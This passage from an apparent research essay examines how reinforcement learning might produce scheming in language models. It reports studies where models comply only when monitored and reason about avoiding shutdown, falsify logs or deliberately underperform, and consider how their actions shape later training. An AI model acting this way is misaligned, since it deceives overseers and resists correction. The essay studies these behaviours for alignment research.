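The idea that training creates the goal faces a different difficulty. Gradient descent follows the slope at the current weights, so every small change has to raise the reward. Making a model's short-term curiosity slightly longer-term may not lead to any scheming, and if it doesn't, the change brings no extra reward. Carlsmith compares this to someone who mostly wants to spend time with their family. Tiny changes to the strengths of their synapses would probably not make them devoted to the far future. Still, Carlsmith doesn't rule out that training could create such a goal, because the space of possible weights has so many dimensions that it may contain gradual paths nobody would have guessed, as happened with the evolution of the eye.

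Hitchhiking avoids this difficulty, because a side effect doesn't have to raise the reward at any step. But training also doesn't steer side effects toward a particular result. If scheming earned more reward, training would keep adjusting the model's goal until it motivated scheming. With hitchhiking, shared weights might make a model plan further ahead and care somewhat more about later consequences without these changes ever combining into a goal that gives it a reason to scheme.

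Hitchhiking and direct reward can also work together. Carlsmith describes a case in which some scheming-like reasoning arises among many other drives, and training then strengthens it step by step because it raises the reward. Hitchhiking could produce the initial reasoning in such a case.

### Training as a correction

The third premise is false for any disposition that lowers reward in training. Training penalises such a disposition, though only weakly while it is rare, as with B in the three-weight example.

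Developers can also add situations that bring the disposition out. Carlsmith suggests letting the coin-collecting model give up coins now for more coins later, and training against that choice. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it does, it may turn down the later coins because it is scheming. Developers may not know when the model reaches that point, and one that has learned from vast amounts of text may be close to it from the start. Nor can they list every long-term goal worth testing for.

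Training has nothing to correct if a disposition never shows in training. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Training Natural Schemers*. They first gave Kimi K2.6, a large open model, traits that each seem harmless on their own. The model aimed to help as many people as possible over time, treated rules as means to an end, and knew how oversight works. It valued its own continued operation only as a way to help people later. This preparation included no examples of scheming.

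They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on three tasks, each with a company policy that limited how much it could help. In one, it had to recommend an expensive plan to customers who needed only the free one. In another, it had to do minimal work for non-paying users, and in the third, it had to withhold answers on sensitive topics. The reward depended on the quality of the work and on whether the model followed the policy. Every training episode was monitored, so a model that always followed the policy would earn the same reward as one that followed it only when monitored.

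The compliance gap in the table is the rate of following the policy when monitored minus the rate when unmonitored, in percentage points. The last two columns give the share of monitored episodes in which the model reasoned about oversight as a means to its goal. Figures after training come from four runs per task and are averages for the gap and ranges for the reasoning.

| Task | Gap before | Gap after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
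|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 | 95 | 11% | 99–100% |
| Sensitive topics | 18 | 43 | 26% | 92–99% |
| Minimal work | 1 | 61 | 2% | 97–99% |

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues give an example of the model's reasoning from before this training. The reasoning is that the free plan suits a non-profit organization, but with the concern that a reviewer is watching. If the company withdrew the model for breaking the policy, according to this reasoning, future visitors would lose its help.

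Mitrani Hadida and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on a control model that had learned about tools and oversight but had not received the other traits. In two of the three tasks, its behaviour afterwards did not depend on monitoring. In the third it did to some extent, but apparently because the model was following the policy, not because it was reasoning about oversight. They conclude that the earlier preparation, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the effect. But the control had also received much less fine-tuning, so the comparison can't establish whether the content of the traits or the amount of training made the difference.

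### What the reward selected

The growth of scheming in that study doesn't count as a side effect just because the grader never checked for scheming. It also depends on whether scheming was correlated with reward in the samples. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely followed the sales policy. When it did under monitoring, a judge model attributed 71% of the cases to avoiding shutdown so that it could keep helping people. A separate classifier found reasoning of this general kind in only 11% of all monitored sales episodes. The reasoning was thus concentrated in the answers that earned reward, and training reinforced it along with them. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues similarly say that reinforcement learning tends to amplify whichever motive dominates the compliant answers.

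The widening gap is also mostly a direct effect. Before training, the model followed the sales policy in 9.9% of monitored episodes and in no unmonitored ones. After training, the gap averaged 95 points, so unmonitored compliance was still at most 5%. Training changed the behaviour it rewarded, and the change hardly spread to unmonitored episodes. Greater spread through shared weights would have made the model comply more in unmonitored episodes, so overlap can correct a hidden disposition as well as strengthen one. Some runs on the other two tasks did begin to show more unmonitored compliance with further training.

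The spread to other tasks is closer to hitchhiking. All 12 trained models showed a clear compliance gap on the two tasks they had not trained on. The gap averaged between 42 and 92 points, depending on the pair of tasks. It also appeared when the information about monitoring was presented in a different form. But all three tasks involve the same conflict between a restrictive policy and a user's interests.

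Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on a less similar test, in which the model had to summarize a spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model. It misrepresented or left out the recommendation in 13% of episodes before reinforcement learning and in 4.5% to 11% afterwards. The early preparation had also made the model answer more harmful requests and lie more on the MASK benchmark. Reinforcement learning reversed the increase in harmful answers, but training on the sales task made the lying worse.

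The size of the effect also depends on the researchers' choices. They worded each task to make avoiding shutdown for the users' sake as common a motive as possible, and they trained for only 20 steps. The result held fully in Qwen3.8-27B, partly in a larger Qwen model and not at all in the Nemotron models. A compliance gap alone is also ambiguous. Before reinforcement learning, the control's gap on the sales task was 35 points, compared with 10 for the prepared model, although the control mostly followed the policy for its own sake.

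### Alignment training after capability training

Developers usually follow capability training with alignment training, which could undo a strategic disposition. OpenAI compared o3 at the end of its capability training with the released model, and the results differed by test:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming in the released model | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions in the released model |
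|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In a third test, which used an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The improvement on falsifying logs may be real, or the model may have stopped writing its metagaming down, and OpenAI could not yet tell which. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* raises the concern that a model that reasons about graders could get through alignment training by changing its beliefs about what they want, without changing its values.

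### A manner of speaking or a goal

A model can start to talk like a schemer without pursuing a goal. The benefits of scheming come later, so it works only if the model's goals stay roughly the same from one conversation to the next. Narrowly trained models often lack goals this stable.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 questions, 20 times each. They chose short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer, so that ambiguity and indifference would be unlikely to explain any disagreement. Another model then sorted the 20 answers into groups that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the incoherence on a question is

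$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. It is 1 if all the answers are compatible and 2 if they split evenly between two positions.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 were less coherent, with $H$ higher by 0.10 to 0.85, or roughly 2.5 positions for the least coherent. The version trained on insecure code described itself in five incompatible ways when asked who it was. Another, trained on harmless facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, was just as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was, although earlier work had described it as taking on Hitler's persona.

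These results weaken the inference from emergent misalignment to scheming. A 20% misalignment rate could come from a model with one hostile goal that it usually conceals, or from a model that takes a different position each time. The second kind of model could hardly carry out a plan across many conversations.

Incoherence is only partial protection, though, because an agent may work on one long task for hours, and a harmful plan has to last only that long. The two least coherent models also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on school maths problems, so some of the contradictions may reflect general damage. Graham and colleagues restored normal coherence in models trained on politically slanted economics by adding harmless data, although they tried this only a few times.

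All of these models came from supervised fine-tuning. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that the preparation had made their model's preferences less consistent across scenarios, but that reinforcement learning reduced consistency only a little further. The findings on incoherence may therefore not carry over to dispositions that reinforcement learning strengthens.

### Good side effects and resistance to change

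Shared weights do not inherently favour scheming over honesty. The model that Shen penalized for breaking one kind of rule also respected other kinds, and a developer might use this spread deliberately. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that, before reinforcement learning begins, developers give a model a harmless wish to score well and link it to good motives. When training then strengthens this wish, the good motives might grow with it. The proposal was untested when published, and Redwood Research was unsure whether the wish would instead displace the good motives.

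Good dispositions can also survive later training. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and later capability training weakened the effect only slightly. If solving problems strongly reinforced scheming through shared weights, we would expect a larger relapse. But the model often recognized that it was being tested, which accounts for some of its good behaviour.

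A model may try to protect its good dispositions. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons about how its actions could shape later models. For example, it considers that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely in future. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test scenarios did not mention training. GLM-5.3 seemed to think its developers wanted the goals it was protecting, but a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals.

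Højmark and Newman think the reasoning most likely developed from metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, it extends a habit that may have been rewarded. No experiment links it to parameters shared with rewarded problem-solving.

### An experiment to separate direct reward from hitchhiking

Counting how often a trait appears before and after training can't distinguish the two effects. Soubki and colleagues use a more detailed account of the change, the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

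$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb E[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $T$ is the average level of the trait, $s$ is the trait's score for one answer, and $\omega$ is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The second term is zero if the score depends only on the text. In their experiment with internal features, estimates from the first term correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes.

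However, $\omega$ includes every change in an answer's probability, whatever caused it. In the first step of the three-weight example, $\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$ for behaviour B is about 0.001, although B's covariance with the advantage is exactly zero. An experimenter therefore needs both covariances. The covariance with the advantage indicates what reward selected, and a change in a behaviour without that covariance suggests hitchhiking or drift.

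The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers a baseline for the direct effect. It predicts that a behaviour's log-weight grows in each batch by

$$\kappa\eta\,f\,\bar A$$

where $f$ is the share of samples with the behaviour, $\bar A$ is their average advantage, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training method. A strategic disposition that grew much faster than this would be a candidate for hitchhiking. The comparison is only approximate, because a constant fitted to observed growth may already include some side effects.

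A stronger test would remove the direct effect of reward on strategic reasoning. A judge could label each training answer by whether it contains such reasoning, and the trainer could compute advantages separately for answers with and without it. For example, in a group of eight answers, two might discuss the grader and both be correct, while two of the other six are correct. Ordinary GRPO gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, so it reinforces discussing the grader. If the trainer instead subtracts the average reward of each subgroup and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the two answers that discuss the grader get 0, and the others get +0.67 if correct and −0.33 if wrong. The average advantage is then zero for both kinds of answer, so the training no longer directly favours strategic reasoning, but the model still learns to solve problems.

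The experimenter would compare this run with ordinary GRPO and with a run that shuffles the rewards within each group to show how much drift to expect. Each version would need many seeds because Kim and Choi's results varied so much between runs. The tests would use prompts unlike the training tasks, some monitored and some not. If strategic behaviour grew under ordinary GRPO but not with separate averages, reward had been selecting it. If it still grew with separate averages, in a consistent direction and by more than in the shuffled runs, that would be evidence of hitchhiking.

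The labels are the weak point because the judge will miss any reasoning about the grader that the model doesn't write down, and reward will go on selecting it. The experimenter could check for this by recomputing the gradient overlap during the run, as Kim and Choi did, and testing whether it predicts the change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. For scheming, the experimenter would also have to sample the same choices repeatedly, because a higher probability of scheming-like words doesn't show that the model keeps to one goal.
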